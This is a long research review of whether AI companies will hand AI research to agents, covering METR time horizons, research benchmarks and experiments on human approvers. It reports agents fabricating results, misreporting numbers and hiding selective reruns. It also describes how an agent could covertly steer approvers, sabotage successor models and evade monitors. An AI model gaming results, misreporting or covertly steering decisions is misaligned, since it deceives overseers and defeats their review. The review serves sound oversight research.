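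However, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that where a person must approve every action, the person will usually become a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor will win. On this point they nearly agree with Pistillo and colleagues. The controls they expect to last are audits, monitoring, limited permissions, automatic shut-offs, reversible actions and systems that pass difficult cases to a person. By their standard, a company whose staff read almost none of their agents' activity could still count as in control if its monitors worked, but Pistillo and colleagues would say that it had already handed over much of its review.

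In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues objected in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google never defined what counted as human intervention. But they agreed there was growing evidence that agents can work almost autonomously for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks. Agents' limitations therefore will not keep people involved indefinitely, so the case for restraint has to rest on companies' incentives.

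The same project shows one way a company might respond to those incentives. After the agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run, Google added anti-cheating measures, including an agent to detect and prevent cheating, and ran the task again. The company cared about control, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but it gave some of the checking to another agent.

### Self-driving cars and internal research

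Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars as evidence that carelessness costs companies money. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla was also aggressive and faced lawsuits, though it was too early to say how much this would hurt the company. Fortune (2024) reported that Waymo was expanding while Cruise, which had been banned after an accident the year before, agreed to recall 1,200 cars because of problems with hard braking.

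Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause the success. Their explanation is plausible, though it rests on only four companies. But it is better evidence that regulators restrain companies than that market forces do. They call the role of regulation small but helpful, yet they also say that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind. If no regulator had been able to take its cars off the road, Cruise might have apologised and continued operating them.

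In Narayanan and Kapoor's historical examples, steamboat operators, mine owners, meatpackers and clothing manufacturers competed by neglecting safety, because workers or customers suffered the harm. This ended when regulation made the companies pay for it. With social media, where it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, they concede that market forces were arguably not enough and regulators were slow.

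As with self-driving, many of the mistakes AI agents make in internal research hurt the company that uses them. If agents run a broken experiment, the developer loses the chip time and perhaps a month of progress. It therefore has a strong reason to check for ordinary incompetence, even in a close race.

In other ways, research is more like social media. A car crash happens in public, and it is clear whose car it was, but if an agent puts a flaw into training data, the effects may appear months later in a different model and look like an ordinary bug. Agents don't need a regulator's permit to choose experiments, and there are no passengers to report problems. If the flawed model harms the public, the company may bear only part of the damage. Takeover scenarios depend on this kind of hidden failure, since a misaligned agent that wanted to influence its successor would try to make its work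 look good.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about races to develop AI methods than about races to deploy applications, because they think most risks come from deployment. They also expect AI's role in AI development to keep growing gradually. They don't claim that their argument settles what happens inside AI companies, and a company could hand over a lot of research to AI agents without contradicting them.

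*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, even though hospitals are careful about buying official prediction tools. It says the reasons for slow adoption mostly don't apply inside AI companies, because they face little regulation and are extremely skilled at using AI.

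This is a good answer to the claim that AI companies will be slow to use agents, but it does less to show that they will give up decisions. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to look for problems in a treatment plan still decides on the treatment. The most aggressive company also matters only if it can keep up, which takes many chips and competent researchers. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that even the more cautious companies are reckless. It accuses Anthropic of changing voluntary commitments at the last minute when the company could not meet them. If that is a fair description, a company's promise to keep people in charge is worth little until the company has kept it against its own interests.

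Regulation could penalize companies for carelessness in research too, but it may come late. In another essay from May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments need a stronger justification for restrictions based on anticipated harm than for those based on demonstrated harm. They were writing mainly about misuse of AI, where attacks have victims and the harm is therefore easier to demonstrate. Sabotage inside a company might cause no demonstrated harm until the resulting flawed model was already in use.

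### Keeping the signature and losing the decision

Both sides could be partly right. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Pistillo and colleagues draw from that paper the general rule that when agents prepare the options and the recommendation, the people with the right to decide tend to approve what the agents propose. They also cite a trial in which people usually chose the option their AI agent covertly favoured.

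If a research director must approve 50 proposals a week but has time to examine only five, and signs them all, the agents in effect decide the other 45. Competition could cause this by increasing the number of proposals, without anyone abolishing human approval. The company could still report truthfully that a person authorizes every proposal.

Accepting a deputy's proposal without checking it can be sensible if the deputy knows the details better than the boss and wants roughly the same outcome. But the boss cannot be sure of an AI agent's goals, and a misaligned agent could use its better knowledge to get a harmful plan approved.

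In 2024, an international group of scientists called for a rule that no AI system improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has established what would make such approval meaningful. They recommend that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and that they not rely on AI to assess the evidence without strong grounds for trusting the AI. An approver who met that standard would have real authority, but would need time that a company in a close race may not want to give.

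Companies could find out how much real authority their approvers have by planting flaws in proposals and counting how many of those proposals the approvers reject. Pistillo and colleagues suggest extending their planted-flaw test to approvals in this way. American airport security already does something similar by projecting fake images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

### Observations that would favour each side

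The present division of labour is weak evidence for either competition or restraint. If agents write most of the code while executives still approve releases, the reason could be competition, since approving a release takes little time, or restraint, since a bad release could do the company serious damage. The two explanations differ more clearly on what would happen if circumstances changed.

| Observation | If competition dominates | If restraint dominates |
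|---|---|---|
| A rival catches up with the leader | The leader drops human checks that it had called essential | Checks stay wherever failure would be expensive |
| The leader pulls further ahead | It restores some of the checks | Little changes |
| Companies choose which checks to drop | The slowest go first, even on dangerous steps | The least useful go first, even if they are quick |
| Agents cause a serious failure | Work soon resumes at the old pace | The company accepts a lasting delay, even if rivals do not |
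| One company supervises much less than the others | It gains on them | It loses time to broken experiments and incidents |

Companies will also drop checks if agents become reliable enough not to need them, so a dropped check is not in itself evidence of competitive pressure. The evidence would be much stronger if the company's own tests showed that the check was still catching serious faults when managers removed it in response to a rival's progress.

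## Controlled tests of agents on machine-learning research

If agents were reliable enough, a company could drop its human checks with little risk. Outsiders can test how reliable agents are by giving them research tasks and comparing their results with those of skilled people. The best agents now match or beat experts at some tasks where a score shows how well they are doing. But they still mostly fail to produce research that an expert would accept, and they often report success anyway.

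### Tasks with a clear measure of success

METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave agents and human experts the same seven machine-learning problems and the same amount of time. Agents of that period did better than experts under short time limits but worse under long ones, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of such tests.

METR has since combined RE-Bench with other software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks to measure time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and the average of their successful times counts as a task's length. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

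chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If β is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 10 hours and a 99% horizon of 24 minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

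In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements of public models on 20 November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal also cites figures by the investor Ramez Naam for the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. They imply roughly 5 to 11 hours by extrapolation from METR's chart, but only 9 minutes on real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

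Part of that gap exists because METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score most of them. The human times come from people new to the problem, and someone who already knew the project would need less time. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

Long horizons have also become hard to measure. By May 2026, METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable, because its tasks were too easy to tell the best models apart. For example, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, but the human completion times for the new set are mostly estimates.

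Errors in the human times matter much more for the length of the time horizons than for how fast they double. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for such errors. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

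Even a correct doubling time can be misleading. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that AIs have almost as much trouble with 2-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones, but that difficulty rises steadily with task length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so progress in the later period was more impressive than the chart suggests.

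METR's update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's staff to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, an improvement on a year earlier, when every model was clearly below it.

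The way developers train models may explain why judgement lags behind. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which works well in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answer. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, since it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread gradually, told MIT Technology Review that the poor results on open-ended tasks were no surprise. But METR has too few tasks of this kind to predict how fast models will improve at them.

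### How errors add up when nobody checks

An agent that succeeds half the time can be very useful to someone who can tell when it has failed, because they can rerun it until it succeeds, which takes two attempts on average. Without a check, the agent builds its next step on the failed one. If a project has n steps that must all be right, and the agent gets each right independently with probability p, the whole project succeeds with probability p^n.

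| Success at each step | Project of 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | practically never |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

This is why the 80% horizon is a better guide to unsupervised work than the 50% horizon, though 80% reliability is still far too low for long projects. An agent needs to be right 99% of the time at each step to finish a ten-step project nine times out of ten. The agent in the earlier example has a 50% horizon of a full working week, but it reaches 99% reliability only on tasks that would take a person less than half an hour.

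Checking each step changes the picture a great deal. Suppose a checker catches a share c of the failed steps, never rejects a good one, and sends the failures back until something passes. The share of accepted steps that are right is then

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

If an agent gets each step of a project right 80% of the time, and a checker catches 90% of its failures and makes it retry until none is detected, each step ends up right 97.6% of the time. A ten-step project then succeeds 78% of the time, compared with 11% without the checker. If the checker catches only half the failures, the project succeeds 31% of the time. The checker could be another program, so a company might let imperfect agents work without people as long as their errors were easy to detect.

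The arithmetic treats failures as independent, but in METR's data they aren't. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Sending work back doesn't help with tasks at which the agent always fails. But a company that knew which tasks its agents always get right could hand over only those, and long projects made up of them would be much less likely to fail than the table suggests.

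### Inventing a better method

In most of METR's tasks, somebody already knows that a solution exists. Epoch AI's InnovationEval is closer to real research because the agents must find an improvement themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe the task as inventing a new post-training technique that beats a strong existing method. Post-training is the stage in which a developer improves a model after its initial training. Owen and Bye compared the results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique human researchers had recently published, which trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes.

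Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen that paper. Each could use 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip) but had no internet access. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods, but its technique also made training much slower. After comparing scores at similar training times and excluding gains that fell outside the task, Owen and Bye put Sol's result at 15%.

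Newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, but even they did not match SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partially copying SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the paper's text, and it still fell short. They conclude that agents have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

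InnovationEval has so far tested only one innovation, SDPO. Its comparison with people is harder on the agents than it looks, because SDPO was published because it worked. Other researchers have presumably used as much compute on ideas that failed, so 15% of SDPO's gain may be close to what a typical expert would achieve with 3,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI could test this by giving several human teams the same task and budget.

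### Choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did have people attempt the same tasks. *TasteVal* tests the part of research taste that matters once somebody has chosen a problem: designing experiments and interpreting the results. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. The human experts worked with the same coding agent, so neither side gained from being better at programming.

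The eight tasks included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours. If the best expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2.

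Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. With so few tasks, the uncertainty is large (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), but Opus 5.5 probably chooses experiments better than the experts did. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Newer models reach a given score much sooner, but final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

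By this measure, better taste has the same effect as more computing power, so it matters to the dispute over whether a shortage of chips would hold back automated research. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, 30 times the labour would make progress only 1.9 times as fast. If agents also got 2.3 times as much out of each hour of chip time, progress would be about 4.3 times as fast.

That would require the result to carry over to frontier research, where feedback is slower. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick, easily verified results, and they say this may overstate progress. A researcher who plans a large training run gets few results, and each one is expensive. TasteVal also measures how well a model uses a single chip to run one experiment after another, while a company would want to know how well it divides ten thousand chips among experiments.

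### Producing a whole paper

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents choose the question as well. In their test, ResearchArena, each agent received a computer-science topic, such as interpretability or operating systems, and had to find an idea, run the experiments and write a paper. The three agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (on Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (on GPT-5.4) and Moonshot's Kimi Code (on K2.5). Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 topics, producing 117 papers in total at about $9 apiece.

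An automated reviewer that saw only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, and human submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, 5.42. But this reviewer could hardly tell good papers from bad ones. It scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, while human reviewers had put them 1.52 points apart. When Zhang and colleagues used reviewing agents that could also inspect the code and results, all three agents that had written papers scored lower. Team members then examined every paper and found none that met the standard of a top conference. Many experiments were too small to support a conclusion or left out parts of what the agent had planned.

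A human researcher would also struggle to produce a top conference paper for $9, and the people who examined the papers knew that agents had written them. But expert judges raised similar complaints in two longer case studies. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents did all the engineering, including repairing their computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, while people only helped with things like passwords and deadlines. The experts objected mainly to the conclusions, and called one of them "a huge leap" from limited experiments.

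*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed the follow-ups to their own papers. To avoid vague standards of quality, the study asked them to list the conditions that each follow-up had to meet. Each agent attempted all 15. The agents knew the conditions from the start and had the original code and data, internet access and no time limit. None of their 135 submissions met all the conditions.

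This grading is very strict. A paper with 30 conditions to meet and a 98% chance of meeting each one would pass only 55% of the time. Lee and colleagues did not have people write the same follow-ups, so nobody knows how many human papers would have passed. The subjects were mostly physical sciences, such as plasma physics and quantum computing, in which AI companies' agents get less practice than in machine learning. Still, the strict grading alone is unlikely to explain why all 135 attempts failed.

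### Nine hundred agents for twelve weeks

A company that delegated its research would run many agents together, and they might correct one another's mistakes. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study of such a group by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents belonging to 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models. People supplied hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers. The agents reviewed one another's work and founded a journal.

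To see how original the work was, Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones) with 166 papers on the same subject that major conferences had accepted.

| | Agents' studies | Human conference papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

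Most of the agents' studies did no more than diagnose a problem in a test environment that the agents had built. The comparison with conference papers favours people, because conferences reject most papers and prefer new methods, while the agents' studies were not selected in this way. In a broader comparison with ordinary preprints, agents were only slightly behind on novelty and well ahead on rigour. But the judges in that comparison were two AI models that read only the text, and all 21 text-only judges that Ahmad and colleagues tested failed a simple check with scrambled words. The advantage in rigour also came entirely from one laboratory, which had its agents follow a structured procedure for replicating results.

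Working together also had drawbacks. Many of the agents ran on the same models and had the same blind spots, as Trammell's argument about copies would predict. When agents could see each other's scores, they converged on an approach that did well early instead of exploring others.

### False reports of success

When an agent fails and reports the failure, the company loses some computing time. A false report of success is worse, since other agents may build on it or a manager may rely on it. False reports also undermine the checks that could make up for imperfect agents.

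In *Into the Unknown*, 114 of the 135 submissions failed the conditions for integrity. Most often, the paper described work the agent had never done, did not match its own code, or gave numbers that contradicted the records. Only three agents produced papers that passed: GPT-6 Astra with 11 of its 15, GPT-5.6 Sol with 6 and Opus 5.5 with 4. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead may be partly due to bias towards its own work. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a follow-up on wrongly attributed numbers, reports that the judge graded every paper four times and that the final verdict combined the four grades. This evens out random errors but would not remove such a bias.

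The agents in ResearchArena differed just as widely, and the ones with the more impressive papers were not always the more honest.

| Agent | Average score from the text-only reviewer | Papers whose numbers did not match the results | Running time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 31% | 13.0 |
| Codex | 4.93 | 5% | 6.8 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 77% | 4.1 |

A manager who read only the agents' papers would have preferred Claude Code to Codex, although Claude Code's papers were six times as likely to contain false numbers. Codex reported its results accurately but ran small, cautious experiments. Kimi Code seems to have made up results instead of using its available time to produce real ones.

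Other false reports are harder to spot because every number in them is real. When their methods failed in InnovationEval, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results. Training involves chance, so the best of ten runs of a useless method scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the typical run. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but it mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye are unsure whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. Either way, they had to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

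TasteVal reported much less cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn had an auditor based on Opus 5.5 look for it, and the auditor flagged none of the final submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0. People checked only what the auditor flagged, so the figures would leave out any cheating it missed. TasteVal also gave models few opportunities to cheat. The model under test could not run code or see the final test data, and monitors read every message between it and the coding agent. A company could restrict its research agents in the same way, though it would lose some of the convenience of letting one agent do everything.

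The study of 936 agents suggests that agents can catch many errors if they run the code. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. While the journal's referees were unavailable, its editor, also an agent, read the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious flaw in each, such as a program that looked up the answers it was supposed to work out.

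The journal's ordinary referees, which read only the text, did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If referees like these checked an agent that gets 80% of its steps right, they would accept 6 in 16 of the good steps and 5 in 16 of the bad ones. About 83% of the accepted work would then be good, only slightly more than the 80% without referees.

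Running the code does little to catch errors in how the results are interpreted. Agents in the study wrote 552 abstracts reporting no significant effect, and in 68% of those abstracts they treated this as proof that no effect existed. At one point, agents described thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. If a company used such conclusions to choose its next experiments, it could abandon good ideas even if none of its records were false.

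### Better models and larger budgets inside companies

AI companies can reply that outsiders test public models on small budgets, while their own researchers have stronger models and far more chips. Outsiders have little evidence with which to challenge this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR could still share its main conclusions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

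If that is right, agents inside Anthropic are very useful, but they might still be unable to work alone. A company can get a twofold speed-up from agents whose work people check, and Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 4.4 even when people keep a fifth of the work.

Stronger internal models matter most for well-specified tasks. If a company's best model were six months ahead of public ones, and time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, its horizon would be about three times as long as theirs. Judgement and honesty may improve quickly too. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity conditions in *Into the Unknown* almost twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better on their test than models would have done a year earlier. But the newest public models still fall short on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried those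 two and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

The complaint about small budgets is fair for ResearchArena, where a paper cost $9 to produce, and for TasteVal, where models beat the experts at a small fraction of the cost and might have done better with more money. However, Zhang and colleagues repeated some of the ResearchArena work on a faster chip and ruled out computing power as the main obstacle. The complaint applies less to InnovationEval, where the agents spent thousands of dollars on chip time, or to *Into the Unknown*, where six of the problems came with eight powerful chips and agents had no time limit. The agents in *Into the Unknown* took about 14 hours per submission on average and often stopped before the work was complete, so Lee and colleagues restarted them up to five times.

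A company could also run a hundred agents on the same problem and keep the best result. This works well if it can reliably tell which result is best. If the scores are noisy, more runs make a high score by luck more likely. With a useless method, the best of a hundred runs will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above the typical run, compared with 1.5 for the best of ten.

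## Experiments on people who work with and approve agents

When agents' scores are noisy, someone has to judge which results to keep. How much a company gains from delegation therefore depends partly on whether its staff get more done with agents and can judge the results. In experiments, people have misjudged how much AI helped them and have let an agent make most of the judgement calls in an analysis.

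### Slower with AI, but feeling faster

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers listed real tasks from projects they regularly worked on. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip decided for each one whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

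Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they believed it had saved 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects had strict standards for new code, so AI had less room to help than on an unfamiliar or sloppier project. Becker and colleagues warned that many of the causes they found were specific to this setting. The models are also long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how much agents help people now. The developers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust the speed-ups that staff report. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they had results like this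 one in mind.

### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, announced that the data were too unreliable to show how much AI was helping. The raw results were:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
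|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, probably in part because pay had been cut from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI (METR, 2026). One said they avoided tasks that would take them 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

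When developers hold back tasks from a trial, the trial can miss most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 90% on the other four. AI would save 39% of the time overall, but if the developer submits only the first six tasks, the trial would measure a saving of 5%. TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found results consistent with this, with an estimated speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time.

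Some developers also ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and found it hard to report how long a task had taken. If someone supervises three agents for three hours and finishes three tasks, each task took three hours by the clock but only one hour of that person's time.

Much of the time saved by using agents may come from running them in parallel. METR (2026) examined 5,305 records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code and had an AI model estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The person with the largest saving ran more than two main agents at once on average, and nobody else averaged much above 1.5 agents. METR treats the savings figures as loose upper limits because the model tended to overestimate the time needed by hand and because people give agents jobs they would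 otherwise have skipped.

METR concluded in February that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much. METR later estimated a twofold speed-up for Anthropic, but this was for the whole company's progress on well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show how much AI speeds up individual developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies.

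Researchers at METR have since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose). They worked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, chosen at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study compares one model with another, so the speed-up over working without AI could be much larger, or smaller if the older model was a hindrance.

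The refusals are also evidence about delegation. Developers turned down paid work because they would have had to do half of it without AI, and the first trial showed that people can feel faster with AI when they are slower. A company with developers like these could delegate more than the real gains justify, and its developers would resist managers who wanted to take work back from agents.

### Who makes the judgement calls

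Developers can usually run their code to see whether it works, but many research decisions have no such test. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the work and gives advice, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested that assumption on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what causes what. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had raised farms' productivity, then recommend that the board extend the service or end it. Along the way they faced four decisions, each with two reasonable options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

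| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how farms changed over time | Compare farms' levels, with statistical adjustments |
| Farms to assess | Those enrolled in the service | The whole membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |

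For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip secretly set which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent had instructions to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and switch options if the data clearly contradicted the one it favoured.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They would have matched it 50% of the time if it had no influence. To see how many decisions depended on the coin, call that share x and assume that nobody opposed the agent on purpose. Participants then match the agent on all of those decisions and, by luck, on half of the rest:

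x + (1 − x)/2 = 0.86, so x = 0.72

The coin therefore determined about 72% of the decisions. KIberblick reports that participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. Some may have switched because the agent made a good argument. But in 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference shifted the choice by 17 percentage points, a difference too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. However, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An agent could therefore steer the recommendation by influencing the choices that produced the estimate, without arguing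 for it.

When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

### What a human signature is worth

The participants already had the power that a human-approval rule would give them. They could overrule the agent at any point, and submitting the report was up to them. Such a rule guarantees people formal authority, but the experiment shows how much of the real authority can still pass to an agent.

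Suppose agents test a new model for dangerous behaviour before its release. Someone must decide whether borderline answers count as failures and whether to report the average result or the worst one. If the agents decide, their choices can determine a safety committee's conclusion even if the committee debates the report carefully, so a misaligned agent could steer the committee without lying.

A company could copy the experiment to test whether its agents sway the people who approve their work. On a sample of low-stakes decisions, it would secretly randomize which of two reasonable options the agents favour, then count how often the approvers choose that option. Planting flaws in proposals would not reveal this influence, because neither option is flawed. Asking approvers how much they relied on the agent would probably miss it too, since few participants in the experiment mentioned it.

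A second approver adds little if both approvers consult the same model. KIberblick describes a check in which an agent with no assigned preference picked the same five options in 91% of runs. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the researchers warn that teams using one model could produce a false consensus and make AI safety reviews less independent.

None of this shows that people would approve a disastrous plan because an agent recommended it. Both options were defensible, so participants could save time by going along with the agent, with little downside. The cooperative was fictional, so nobody's job or safety was at stake. The participants knew the statistics but were new to the subject. A committee deciding on a release would know its subject, have more than an hour and include people who disagree with one another. The agent was also instructed to take a side, which ordinary agents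 may do less consistently.

Still, IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but the experiment did not vary the stakes.

Keeping agents out of the analysis could make decisions worse. Serious flaws appeared in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without, and the median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. This comparison is much weaker than the main result. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) reports that the group without AI consisted of 11 people who had chosen to work that way, so about three of 50 analyses were flawed with AI and six of 11 without. People who choose to work without AI may also differ in skill.

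### Skilled reviewers and automated aids

Some older experiments in other professions tested reviewers on questions they could get clearly wrong. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which 50 professional mammogram readers examined cases with and without software that helps detect cancer. With the software, the six most skilled readers missed significantly more of the difficult cancers. The group was small, and if the researchers picked these six for their high scores without the software, some of the drop could be luck.

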